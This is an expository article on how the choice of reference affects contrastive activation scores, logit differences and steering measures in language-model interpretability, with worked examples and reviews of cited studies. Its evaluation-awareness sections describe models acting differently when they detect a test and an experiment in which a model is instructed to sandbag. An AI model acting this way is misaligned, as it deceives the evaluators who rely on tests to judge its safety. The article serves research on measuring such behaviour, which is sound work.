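# Reference-dependence and reliability of contrastive activation scores in interpretability

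## What a contrastive activation score is and where its reference enters

A contrastive activation score is a number that researchers compute from inside a language model by comparing two things. They might compare the model's internal state on texts that involve a concept with its state on texts that don't, or compare how strongly the model favours each of two possible next words. They then interpret the difference as a fact about the model, such as whether it represents a statement as true or a request as harmful.

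Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, often use these scores, partly because the basic version is easy to compute, requiring only averages and a subtraction. Every score has a target condition, where the concept should be present, and a reference, which is the prompt set, token or mean activation that the target is compared with. The name of a score usually includes only the target. For example, a "refusal direction" runs from a reference to refusal, but the name leaves out the reference, which the experimenter has to choose.

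### Activations and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, another step transforms each position separately, and both add their output to the existing vector (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*). The activation is therefore a running sum, and anything a researcher adds to it at one layer carries forward to all later layers.

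After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities: $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit is meaningful only in comparison with another. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the baseline of a logit as arbitrary. It also points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning.

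Subtracting activations makes sense only if concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so that moving along a direction strengthens its concept. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Akar assumes it, and most work with contrastive scores does too, explicitly or implicitly.

### Projection on a difference-in-means direction

One example is a score for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built this score in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Several later studies reused their method.

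They began with pairs of prompts. In one pair, both prompts ask the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation and offer the choices (A) Yes and (B) No. The target prompt ends with the answer A and the reference prompt with the answer B. Across each training set they gave the two letters equal shares, so that the direction would not simply encode the difference between "A" and "B". At every layer they recorded the activation at the answer token, averaged over each side, and subtracted:

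$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a(x_j^{-})$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, the plus sign marks target prompts and the minus sign reference prompts. The result is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing it by its length gives $\hat d$, and a new text of $T$ tokens then gets the score

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(x)\cdot \hat d ,$$

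the average over its tokens of how far each activation reaches along the direction.

A researcher can summarise many such scores by reporting the mean projection for a group of texts, but it is more common to report AUROC. This is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two evaluation prompts (the positive cases) score 5 and 2 and two ordinary requests score 3 and 1, the evaluation prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75.

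AUROC depends only on rank order, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. A mean projection and a verdict such as "this prompt looks like a test" do depend on such a constant, so someone has to choose a zero point $a_0$ and score $(a - a_0)\cdot\hat d$, or choose a threshold, which has the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated testing from deployment items in the stages_oversight benchmark, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and applied it unchanged to every other dataset. The reference therefore entered their score twice, through the prompts that fixed the direction and through the benchmark that fixed the threshold.

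Different contrasting prompts can be used to measure the same concept. Nguyen and colleagues built six directions as candidate measures of evaluation awareness, each from a different training set. The sets included yes against no on questions about being evaluated, correct against incorrect answers on the benchmark used for scoring, and theory-of-mind tasks against logged user conversations. At their best layers, the directions reached AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on stages_oversight. The highest came from correct against incorrect answers, although that set had the advantage of coming from the same benchmark.

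In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) uses another construction, the framing pair, which wraps the same task text once in wording that announces an evaluation and once in wording that suggests deployment. Noël observes that the recipe has no rule for choosing the wording. It is not even clear what the opposite of "evaluation" should be. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports an experiment on a model whose output contains a marker that tracks evaluation framing. In that experiment, a system-prompt line denying an evaluation pushed the marker rate close to zero on every dataset, while a line announcing deployment had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the two lines differ in meaning, and there is little reason to expect them to give the same direction when used as references.

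### The logit difference

A second family of scores compares the model's final logits rather than its intermediate activations. Heimersheim and Nanda use a short text in which John and Mary visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. The text stops just before that person's name, and a competent model predicts "Mary". Their preferred measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Subtracting cancels the logits' arbitrary baseline and the effect of any part of the model that only raises the logits of names in general, so the score measures the model's preference for one name over the other.

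The experimenter chooses the reference token, and that choice determines what cancels out of the score. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked which input words led GPT-2 to continue "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". They found that the evidence was "dog" when the reference was "crying" and "stop" when the reference was "walking". Both results are reasonable because the two comparisons answer different questions.

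A change in either term can also increase a difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that simply damages the model will lower the logit of a confidently predicted wrong answer, which raises the logit difference even though the right answer's logit has not risen. They advise checking the individual logits as well.

The reference can combine several tokens or classes. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgement, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, does the same for "Unacceptable" and "No", and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the logit of one of ten confidence classes and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine.

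Even a plain log-probability has an implicit reference, the whole vocabulary, because $\log p_t = z_t - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ subtracts a term computed from every token's logit. This reference affects attribution results in practice. When *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words of a prompt by their influence on a generated token, the rankings for the token's raw logit and its log-probability correlated at only 0.57.

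### Change in behaviour under steering

The remaining family of scores measures the effect of an intervention. A researcher adds a direction $v$, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The score is the resulting change in the model's behavior. The vector $v$ is often a difference-in-means direction, in which case it depends on the reference prompts used to compute it.

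Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they computed the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the answer that does not. They then fitted a straight line to the seven averages and called its slope steerability. This score depends on two references: the prompts used as the reference when building the vector, and the reference token in the logit difference, which is the answer that does not show the trait. Using the slope removes the effect of a constant preference for one answer letter, because such a preference shifts the line without tilting it.

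Other steering scores compare the steered model with fixed end points. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They measured the effect of steering as the share of that gap it closed. Steering along their evaluation-awareness directions closed less than 5%, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt closed 83%. A direction can evidently sort texts fairly well but have almost no effect when used for steering, so a good result on one family of scores does not by itself imply a good result on another.

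Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, use all three kinds of score. They project activations onto a contrastive direction and report AUROC. They subtract the logit of "Deployment" from that of "Evaluation" to trace which prompt words drive the classification. They also count how often an intervention flips the model's classification from evaluation to deployment on 200 prompts. Steering alone flipped 27.0% on average across six models.

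### Word-embedding ancestors

The method is older than today's language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Researchers noticed that differences between these vectors reflect meaning. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The same idea can be extended to measure words along a line between two opposites.

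Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, ordered animals by size by projecting their word vectors onto a line from "small" to "large", and compared the results with human ratings. To avoid relying on a single pair of opposites, they took three words for each end ("small", "little" and "tiny"; "large", "big" and "huge") and averaged the nine possible lines. These lines agreed less than one might expect of near-synonyms. The mean cosine between one line and the average of the other eight was 0.533, an angle of about 57 degrees. They still had more in common than lines for different features, which were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.095.

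*SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) measured how much the choice of seed words affects a score's accuracy. The method averages the vectors of the words at each pole, subtracts one average from the other, and scores a word by its cosine with the result. This is the difference-in-means recipe with seed words in place of prompts. The paper paired each of ten positive seed words with each of ten negative ones and tested how well each of the 100 pairs sorted words by sentiment. "Good" and "bad" reached an AUROC of 0.924, while "happy" and "evil" reached only 0.672. Some of that difference is unsurprising, since "happy" and "evil" are not really opposites.

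Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each seed word raised the average from 0.782 to 0.806 and the worst case to above 0.712. But larger poles did not always improve the result, as poles drawn from the extremes of two established sentiment dictionaries gave 0.778 and 0.675.

Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, applied the method to BERT, an earlier language model whose vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. Those vectors are activations, so the resulting score is nearly the modern one. Lucy et al. also showed that automatically expanding a pole can add words related to the wrong sense. For example, on an axis from "green" to "experienced", the neighbours of "green" include "red".

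### What researchers use evaluation-awareness scores to claim

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test overstates the model's safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results were unreliable.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness from a model's behaviour in two ways. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often models bring up testing unprompted, and separately asks them to tell evaluation data from deployment data. However, Nguyen and colleagues argue that asking a model whether it is being tested may give it the idea, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* notes that monitoring outputs will miss any awareness a model acts on without mentioning. Activation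 scores are attractive because they seem to avoid both problems.

Researchers have based fairly large claims on contrastive activation scores. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.3-70B represents the difference between testing and deployment, and existing safety tests as artificial. Their score classed 100% of the prompts in one deception dataset as test-like, along with 94.2% in another but only 37% in a third. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, suggest that evaluators steer models away from evaluation awareness to get more trustworthy results.

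In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that each model's largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 grew with size as a power law, and proposed using the curve to forecast this distance for larger models. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) followed much the same procedure on 11 models and did not find a power law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586.

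### Reliability, validity and comparing models

A score is reliable if another, equally good procedure would have given the same number. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points out that in tests built from prompts, the prompt is the measuring instrument, and there are many valid ways to word it. Small technical choices can also affect the result. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B under three chat templates (the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's), and the default template gave a substantially higher AUROC peak than the others. They concluded that the other templates reduced the model's apparent awareness, but it is at least as natural to read the difference as a sign that the measurement may be unreliable. Noël found that the choice of framing pair alone can reverse the trend with model size.

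A score is valid if it tracks the intended concept. A count of the characters in a prompt is perfectly reliable, but it does not measure awareness. Lucy and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when health occupations scored as close to "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work among the sick. Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary user requests scored as test-like when they were maths questions that resembled a benchmark.

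Manek defines evaluation awareness only operationally, as information that separates the two classes of one benchmark. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest projection score of all 11 models, with an AUROC of 0.873. Yet when Manek asked it directly to classify the same items, only 60% of its replies were readable, and 50.8% of those were correct. The model may carry the information but be unable to express it, or the direction may pick up the format of the items, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

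Both questions are harder to answer when the scores come from different models. Within one model, two texts are scored with the same direction, layer and unit of measurement, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the zero point. Two models have no axes in common, so the researcher has to build a new direction in each and usually picks the best layer in each as well. In Manek's data, the best layer is 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 3% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter version. Their AUROCs, 0.792 and 0.730, are on the same scale from 0 to 1, but they may not measure the same thing. Psychometricians study this problem as measurement invariance.

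## What changes in a score when the reference changes

A projection score has the general form

$$s(h) = (h - r)\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $h$ is the activation of the text being scored, $r$ is the zero point, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations on the target and reference prompts. The reference always enters through $\mu_-$. It may also enter through $r$, if the researcher puts the zero point at the reference mean or halfway between the two means. These two roles have very different consequences, so it helps to change one while holding the other still.

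### Moving the zero point

Keep the direction $d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ and replace $r$ by $r'$. The score becomes

$$s'(h) = s(h) + (r - r')\cdot d .$$

The added term does not contain $h$, so every text's score moves by the same amount. The order of the texts, the gaps between their scores and the AUROC do not change.

Moving the zero point shifts every score by the same constant, so levels and signs can change, but the gap between two scores does not. Suppose $d = (2,0)$ and two texts have activations $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. With the zero point at the origin, they score 6 and 2. With the zero point at $(2,2)$, they score 2 and −2. The gap is 4 both times, but anyone who takes a negative score to mean that the concept is absent will reach a different conclusion about the second text. Classifications based on a fixed threshold can also change, unless the researcher shifts the threshold by the same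 constant.

Within one model this is mostly a bookkeeping matter. Between models it is more serious, because each model has its own zero point and therefore its own constant. Suppose the mean score is 6 in one model and 4 in another. Moving the zero point in the higher-scoring model can lower all its scores by 3, which puts the other model ahead, although nothing inside either model has changed. Ranking models by mean projection therefore needs an argument that their zero points correspond. (Psychometricians face an ambiguity of the same form when they know the difficulties of test items in each group only up to a common shift.)

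### Changing the reference mean

Now hold $r$ still and replace $\mu_-$ by $\mu_-'$:

$$s'(h) = s(h) + (h - r)\cdot(\mu_- - \mu_-') .$$

This time the added term does contain $h$, so different texts move by different amounts. The direction itself has turned.

A two-dimensional example is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the first coordinate tracks exam-like formatting and the second tracks mentions of an evaluator. The target prompts have both, with mean $(2,2)$. One researcher picks reference prompts that mention an evaluator but have no exam formatting, with mean $(0,2)$, and gets the direction $(2,0)$. Another picks reference prompts with exam formatting and no evaluator, with mean $(2,0)$, and gets $(0,2)$. With the zero point at the origin, the scores are:

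| Activation of the text | Score with reference mean (0,2) | Score with reference mean (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 6 | 2 |
| (1,3) | 2 | 6 |

If all the positive cases were at $(3,1)$ and all the negative ones at $(1,3)$, changing the reference would lower the AUROC from 1 to 0. Subtraction removes whatever the target and the reference share, so each direction keeps only the feature its reference lacks. Two researchers using different references might both publish their result as "evaluation awareness", though neither has made a mistake.

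In general, two texts $h_1$ and $h_2$ swap places when $(h_1 - h_2)\cdot\mu_+$ lies between $(h_1 - h_2)\cdot\mu_-$ and $(h_1 - h_2)\cdot\mu_-'$. In the example these three numbers are 0, −4 and 4.

Some changes of reference do not affect how texts are ranked. If the new reference mean lies on the line through the two old means, and on the same side of $\mu_+$ as the old one, the direction changes only in length. The ranking also stays the same if the texts do not differ along $\mu_- - \mu_-'$, however far the direction turns. A direction can therefore look robust on a narrow dataset, where the texts hardly vary along $\mu_- - \mu_-'$, but give different rankings on a broader one when the reference changes.

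Such reversals occur in real models. Noël changed only the deployment wording that served as the reference, keeping the evaluation wording, task text, scored items, layer rule and models the same, and the correlation with model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. The target side has just as much influence, as the formula would suggest. When Noël fixed the deployment wording and varied the evaluation wording, both signs appeared in all six cases on Qwen2.5 models.

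### Changing the reference token

A logit difference is also a projection score. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final activation $h$ and that token's fixed unembedding vector. The logit of the target $t$ minus the logit of a reference token $b$ is therefore $h\cdot(w_t - w_b)$, ignoring the normalisation step just before the unembedding. Replacing $b$ changes the projection direction, just as replacing $\mu_-$ does.

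Logits also have the arbitrary baseline described earlier, because adding $\delta$ to all of them multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same $e^{\delta}$, which cancels. The constant $\delta$ can differ between inputs without changing the model's predictions, so a raw logit of 5 on one input and 4 on another may be measured from different baselines.

Consider a vocabulary of three tokens: the target, b and c. Their logits are (5, 3, 1) on input X and (4, 1, 2) on input Y.

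| Score for the target token | Input X | Input Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 5 | 4 | X, but only by convention |
| Logit minus that of b | 2 | 3 | Y |
| Logit minus that of c | 4 | 2 | X |
| Log-probability | −0.143 | −0.170 | X |
| Logit minus the mean of all three | 2 | 1.67 | X |

Adding 2 to all of Y's logits would reverse the comparison in the top row and leave every other row unchanged. Adding a constant can't explain the disagreement between b and c, because the target's logit exceeds b's by more on Y than on X, but exceeds c's by more on X than on Y.

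The last two rows name no single rival, but they weigh the rest of the vocabulary differently. The log-probability can be written as

$$\log p_t = -\log\sum_k e^{-(z_t - z_k)},$$

which depends mostly on the closest rivals. On both inputs the closest rival is 2 behind the target, so the log-probabilities are nearly equal. X comes out slightly ahead because its other rival is 4 behind rather than 3.

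The mean-centred logit is the unweighted average of the differences $z_t - z_k$ over the whole vocabulary, so implausible tokens count as much as plausible ones. If we add a fourth token that fits neither input, with a logit of −1 on X and −9 on Y, the mean-centred logit becomes 3 on X and 4.5 on Y. The order of the two inputs reverses, but the log-probabilities barely change. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the average consists almost entirely of tokens that the model would never produce in that position.

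Researchers centre logits to remove the arbitrary constant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a study of how later parts of a model compensate when a researcher disables an earlier part, centres them at every position. It also notes that if some of the compensation raises all the logits equally, centring hides it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build the centring into the direction by subtracting the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the target token's. They say that this measures how much a component raises the token's probability rather than its raw logit. That is only approximately true, because a component can raise the centred logit by lowering the logits of thousands of irrelevant tokens, which barely changes the probability.

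*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* points out that the gradient of a token's log-probability subtracts the average over all token logits, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the exact local reference for the log-probability, and it changes from prompt to prompt because its weights depend on the input. The paper also found that rankings of prompt words by their influence on a token's log-probability and on its probability correlated at only 0.47. Because one is the logarithm of the other, their gradients are parallel at any single input. But the attribution method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and using the probability gives extra weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

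Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. They observe that once the right answer is the model's top guess, its log-probability hardly rises even if the model's confidence keeps growing. Probabilities are even harder to interpret, because adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. These reasons for preferring the logit difference don't determine which reference token to use. Comparing "Mary" with "John" is useful in a sentence where those are the only two candidates, but many concepts have no such obvious alternative.

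### Several directions with one reference

Researchers often build a set of directions by subtracting the same reference mean from several target means, then use cosines between the directions to see which concepts the model represents similarly. The shared subtraction is enough to make the directions similar.

Let $x_i$, $x_j$ and $r$ be independent random vectors with mean zero and the same expected squared length $L^2$. In a space with many dimensions they are almost perpendicular to each other, so their raw cosines are near 0. After subtracting $r$ from the other two,

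$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - r)\cdot(x_j - r)\big] = \mathbb{E}|r|^2 = L^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}|x_i - r|^2 = 2L^2,$$

and the cosine is close to $L^2/2L^2 = 0.5$. The geometry is simple. Three unrelated points in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart, so they form an equilateral triangle, and the angle at any corner is 60 degrees.

The effect grows with the length of the reference. If $r$ is $\rho$ times as long as the other vectors, the cosine is about $\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$, which gives 0.2 for a reference half as long and 0.8 for one twice as long. Length here means deviation from what all the activations have in common, since the subtraction cancels the common part. Averaging over more reference prompts reduces the deviation that comes from sampling noise, but not the deviation that comes from what the prompts mean.

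Subtracting the grand mean $\bar x$ of all $k$ vectors creates the opposite problem. The resulting deviations add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way. For independent vectors,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - \bar x)\cdot(x_j - \bar x)\big] = -\frac{L^2}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}|x_i - \bar x|^2 = L^2\Big(1-\frac1k\Big),$$

which gives a cosine of about $-1/(k-1)$. That is −0.5 for three concepts and −0.14 for eight. For two concepts it is always exactly −1, whatever the data.

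The same problem occurs in brain imaging. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated the responses of 100 small volumes of brain to faces and houses in two runs. The face and house patterns within a run correlated at 0.3. Subtracting their mean made the correlation −1. It also made houses appear exactly as consistent across runs as faces, although the simulated region had no reliable response specific to houses. The subtraction did not affect whether the two conditions could be told apart. But Garrido and colleagues note that some researchers had interpreted such negative correlations as opposing patterns of brain activity, when the subtraction alone would have produced them.

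A more recent measurement comes from genetics, where biologists switch genes off or on and record how the activity of all the other genes shifts. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) compared each shift with the average shift across ten datasets. The mean cosine was 0.41 with untreated cells as the reference and −0.06 with the average of the treated groups as the reference. The 0.5 derived above does not apply directly here, because these are cosines with an average rather than between pairs. Some of the similarity was biologically real. In one dataset, 46% of treated cells were in a particular phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated ones. A high cosine with a shared reference can come from the reference, from a real effect common to all the conditions, or from both.

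The choice of reference also affected which prediction methods looked good. Viñas Torné and colleagues tested a baseline that predicts the average treated cell for every gene. When they measured changes from untreated cells across all genes, this baseline beat three established methods on all ten datasets at predicting the effect of single genes not seen in training. When they measured changes from the average treated group, every method did poorly. An emotion score could likewise do well by detecting only that a text is not neutral.

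### A case with calm at the origin

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open-weight model, coding tasks with impossible constraints, then sent one of eight messages, whose tones included calm, curious, encouraging, urgent and threatening. For each message type, Usman averaged the final-layer activations at the last token of the responses, then subtracted the calm mean from the other seven means. After this subtraction, the vectors for approval and urgency had a cosine similarity of 0.957, and those for curiosity and urgency had one of −0.252. Usman describes curiosity and urgency as pointing in geometrically opposite directions, and places calm at the origin of a map of the results.

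A cosine of −0.252 is an angle of about 105 degrees, which is some way short of opposite. It is also an angle measured from calm. The published lengths (41.01 for urgency, 34.84 for curiosity) make it possible to move the origin. Write $u$ and $c$ for the urgency and curiosity directions. Seen from urgency, calm lies along $-u$ and curiosity along $c - u$, and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{-u\cdot(c-u)}{|u|\,|c-u|} = \frac{1682 + 360}{41.0 \times 60.1} \approx 0.83 .$$

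With urgency at the origin, the same data would support a paper about how similar calm and curiosity are.

The distances between the means do not depend on the origin, so they are a safer guide. Curiosity is 34.8 from calm and 60.1 from urgency, while calm is 41.0 from urgency, so calm lies roughly between the other two. Approval and urgency are only 11.9 apart, so Usman's finding that they are close together still holds. The claim that urgency has the largest internal signature is less secure, because it means only that urgency is farthest from calm.

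Usman acknowledges that calm is a meaningful prompt, not a neutral one. The calm message states that the constraint cannot be satisfied honestly and asks for the most truthful answer. The two messages that Usman labels positive, curiosity and encouragement, also mention impossibility or honesty, while the three labelled negative do not. The map's main axis matches this positive/negative split with a cosine of 0.951. Usman calls the axis valence-like, but it could equally well reflect which messages contain honesty reminders.

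The map also depends on calm because Usman scaled each of the seven directions to length 1 before subtracting their average and looking for the main axis. Without the scaling, subtracting the average would have cancelled the calm mean completely, and the map would have been the same for any choice of origin.

### When neutral is not halfway

For concepts with two poles, such as sentiment, a neutral reference may seem less arbitrary than the alternatives. If the negative, neutral and positive means lay on a straight line in that order, using the neutral mean as the reference instead of the negative one would make little difference, since the neutral-to-positive and negative-to-positive vectors would have the same direction and differ only in length.

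If they do not lie on a line, the directions differ, and one can say exactly by how much. Writing $\mu_0$ for the neutral mean,

$$\mu_+ - \mu_0 = \tfrac12(\mu_+ - \mu_-) + \Big(\tfrac12(\mu_+ + \mu_-) - \mu_0\Big).$$

The neutral-to-positive direction is half the negative-to-positive direction plus an offset from neutral to the midpoint between negative and positive. The neutral-to-negative direction includes the same offset, so the offset represents something like emotional intensity rather than positivity.

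Suppose the negative mean is at $(-1,0)$, the positive mean at $(1,0)$ and the neutral mean at $(0,-2)$. The pole-to-pole direction is $(2,0)$, and it gives the negative, neutral and positive means scores of −2, 0 and 2, in the expected order. The neutral-to-positive direction is $(1,2)$, and it gives them scores of −1, −4 and 1, so negative texts appear more positive than neutral ones. The directions from neutral to each pole, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, have a cosine of 0.6, although the poles are opposites.

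*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) uses the offset between neutral and the midpoint of the two poles as a direction for steering toward a concept rather than toward one of its poles. If neutral were exactly at the midpoint, this offset would be zero and any measured value would be noise. The paper uses the offset because the ordinary positive-minus-negative vector favours one pole. When used to steer sentiment in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the ordinary vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones.

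There is decent evidence that neutral text lies off the line between negative and positive text. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, studied about 19,000 sentences from fiction, hymns, Facebook posts and other sources, using a model that turns each sentence into one vector. The neutral mean sat to one side of the negative-to-positive axis, and the fiction sentences formed a curved band. The researchers also found that the negative-to-positive direction agreed best with the negative-to-neutral and neutral-to-positive directions, but this is guaranteed because the negative-to-positive vector is the sum of the other two and so lies between them.

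Despite the bend, the pole-to-pole score's rank correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.64 and 0.70, whichever of the three collections supplied the direction and whichever the score was tested on. These results come from a sentence-embedding model, so they may not carry over to the activations of a model that generates text.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied activations in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They had each model classify the emotion in Reddit comments, then measured the distance between each pair of emotions by how accurately a classifier trained on the activations could tell them apart. A map of these distances was V-shaped, with neutral near the point and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Psychologists find a similar shape in human ratings, because strongly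 pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be more intense.

Choi and Weber tested for curvature by comparing an ordinary map with one that measures distance along the data, through chains of near neighbours. In one dimension, the second map preserved neighbourhoods clearly better, by a median of 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral on a standard index. With more dimensions, the difference was generally below 0.03. They conclude that the space is nearly flat overall, with a modest bend.

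Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so very different emotions appear no farther apart than moderately different ones. That ceiling can bend a straight line into an arch on this kind of map. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with cosine distance, which makes the ceiling less likely to explain everything.

A bend that is modest by these measures can still matter a great deal when researchers subtract a neutral mean. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, used this subtraction to find directions for four emotions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. At layer 24, the angry and happy directions had a cosine of +0.69. Kuli then built directions from separate halves of the ten speakers. The angry direction from one half matched the angry direction from the other at 0.65, barely more than it matched surprise, at 0.60. Yet the activations do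 differ between these emotions, since a classifier trained on them at layer 24 separated angry from happy clips with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The shared neutral mean probably accounts for only some of the similarity. Kuli subtracted the same mean for sadness, but the sad direction did not resemble those for anger, happiness and surprise. Unlike sadness, those three emotions are high in arousal, so a common offset for intensity fits the pattern better.

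Kuli also removed the main component that the four directions share, after which the cosine between angry and happy fell to −0.56. Removing that component forces a weighted sum of the four remainders to be zero, much as subtracting a grand mean does. If three similar directions carry most of the weight, their cosines should land near $-1/(3-1) = -0.5$ through arithmetic alone, so the negative cosine does not show that the model treats anger and happiness as opposites. In steering tests, a speech classifier gave the model's output a probability of anger of 0.184 with the full direction, 0.288 with half the shared component removed, and 0.016 with all of it removed, which suggests that the shared component was not just an artefact.

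The table lists which conclusions hold under each change. "Not in general" means that a conclusion may still hold for a particular dataset, but someone has to check.

| Conclusion | New zero point, same direction | New reference prompts | New reference token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of texts within one model, and AUROC | Survives | Not in general | Not in general |
| Size of the gap between two texts | Survives | Not in general | Not in general |
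| Sign of a score, or verdict at a fixed threshold | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Order of two models by mean score | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Order of two models by AUROC | Survives | Not in general | Not in general |
| Cosine between two directions with a shared reference | Survives | Not in general | Not in general |
| Distance between two target means, or logit gap between two target tokens | Survives | Survives | Survives |

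## Choosing the reference when building the score

Anyone who builds a contrastive score has to choose what to subtract to get the direction and where to put zero along it. Changing what is subtracted can change how the texts rank, while moving zero only shifts all the scores by the same amount. Most recipes combine the two choices, so it is easy to set the zero point without noticing.

### An opposite pole

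The most obvious reference for a concept is its opposite, such as cold for hot or honest for deceptive. Here $\mu_-$ is the mean activation on prompts for the opposite, so the direction $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ leaves out whatever the two sides share, such as topic and grammar. The method assumes that the concept has an opposite and that the two sets of prompts differ only in that concept.

Grand and colleagues tested whether their word-vector projections need both poles of a feature, such as "big" and "small", using 52 combinations of a category and a feature. With both poles, the projections ordered a median of 66% of item pairs the same way people did. The median fell to 58% with only the high pole and to 50%, no better than guessing, with only the low pole. The median correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.18 with only the high pole and to 0 with only the low pole. Presumably the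 vector for "big" contains a great deal besides size, and subtracting "small" removes much of it.

Prompts are harder to match than words. One way to see what a pair of prompts has failed to cancel comes from Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*. The logit lens is an older technique that multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding vectors to see which tokens it favours. Tuomi subtracts two activations first:

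$$\Delta z = W_U\,(h_1 - h_2),$$

where the rows of $W_U$ are the unembedding vectors. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" separately give words like "not" and "more" in the middle layers. Their difference gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious", and the reverse difference gives "grooming" and "Paw".

Small mismatches between the two prompts can spoil the result. When Tuomi wrote "the" instead of "The" at the start of one prompt, the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 dropped from rank 3 to rank 12. In another pair, ending one prompt with "boring" and the other with "dull" made the difference vector about ten times as long at the first layer and filled the list with word endings such as "ers" and "ly". Tuomi recommends opening both prompts with the same few words and matching the token at which the activation is read. If the aim is to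 find information that the model stores for later use, the model should also predict the same next token for both prompts.

Tuomi then tested whether the readings depend on the random values a model starts training from, by running four contrasts (sentiment, temperature, time and nationality) through five versions of Pythia-410M trained on the same data from different starting values. The top ten tokens hardly matched between versions, with a mean overlap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in all 20 combinations of model and contrast, the difference favoured words for the target concept over words for its opposite, by margins of 2.8 to 5.9.

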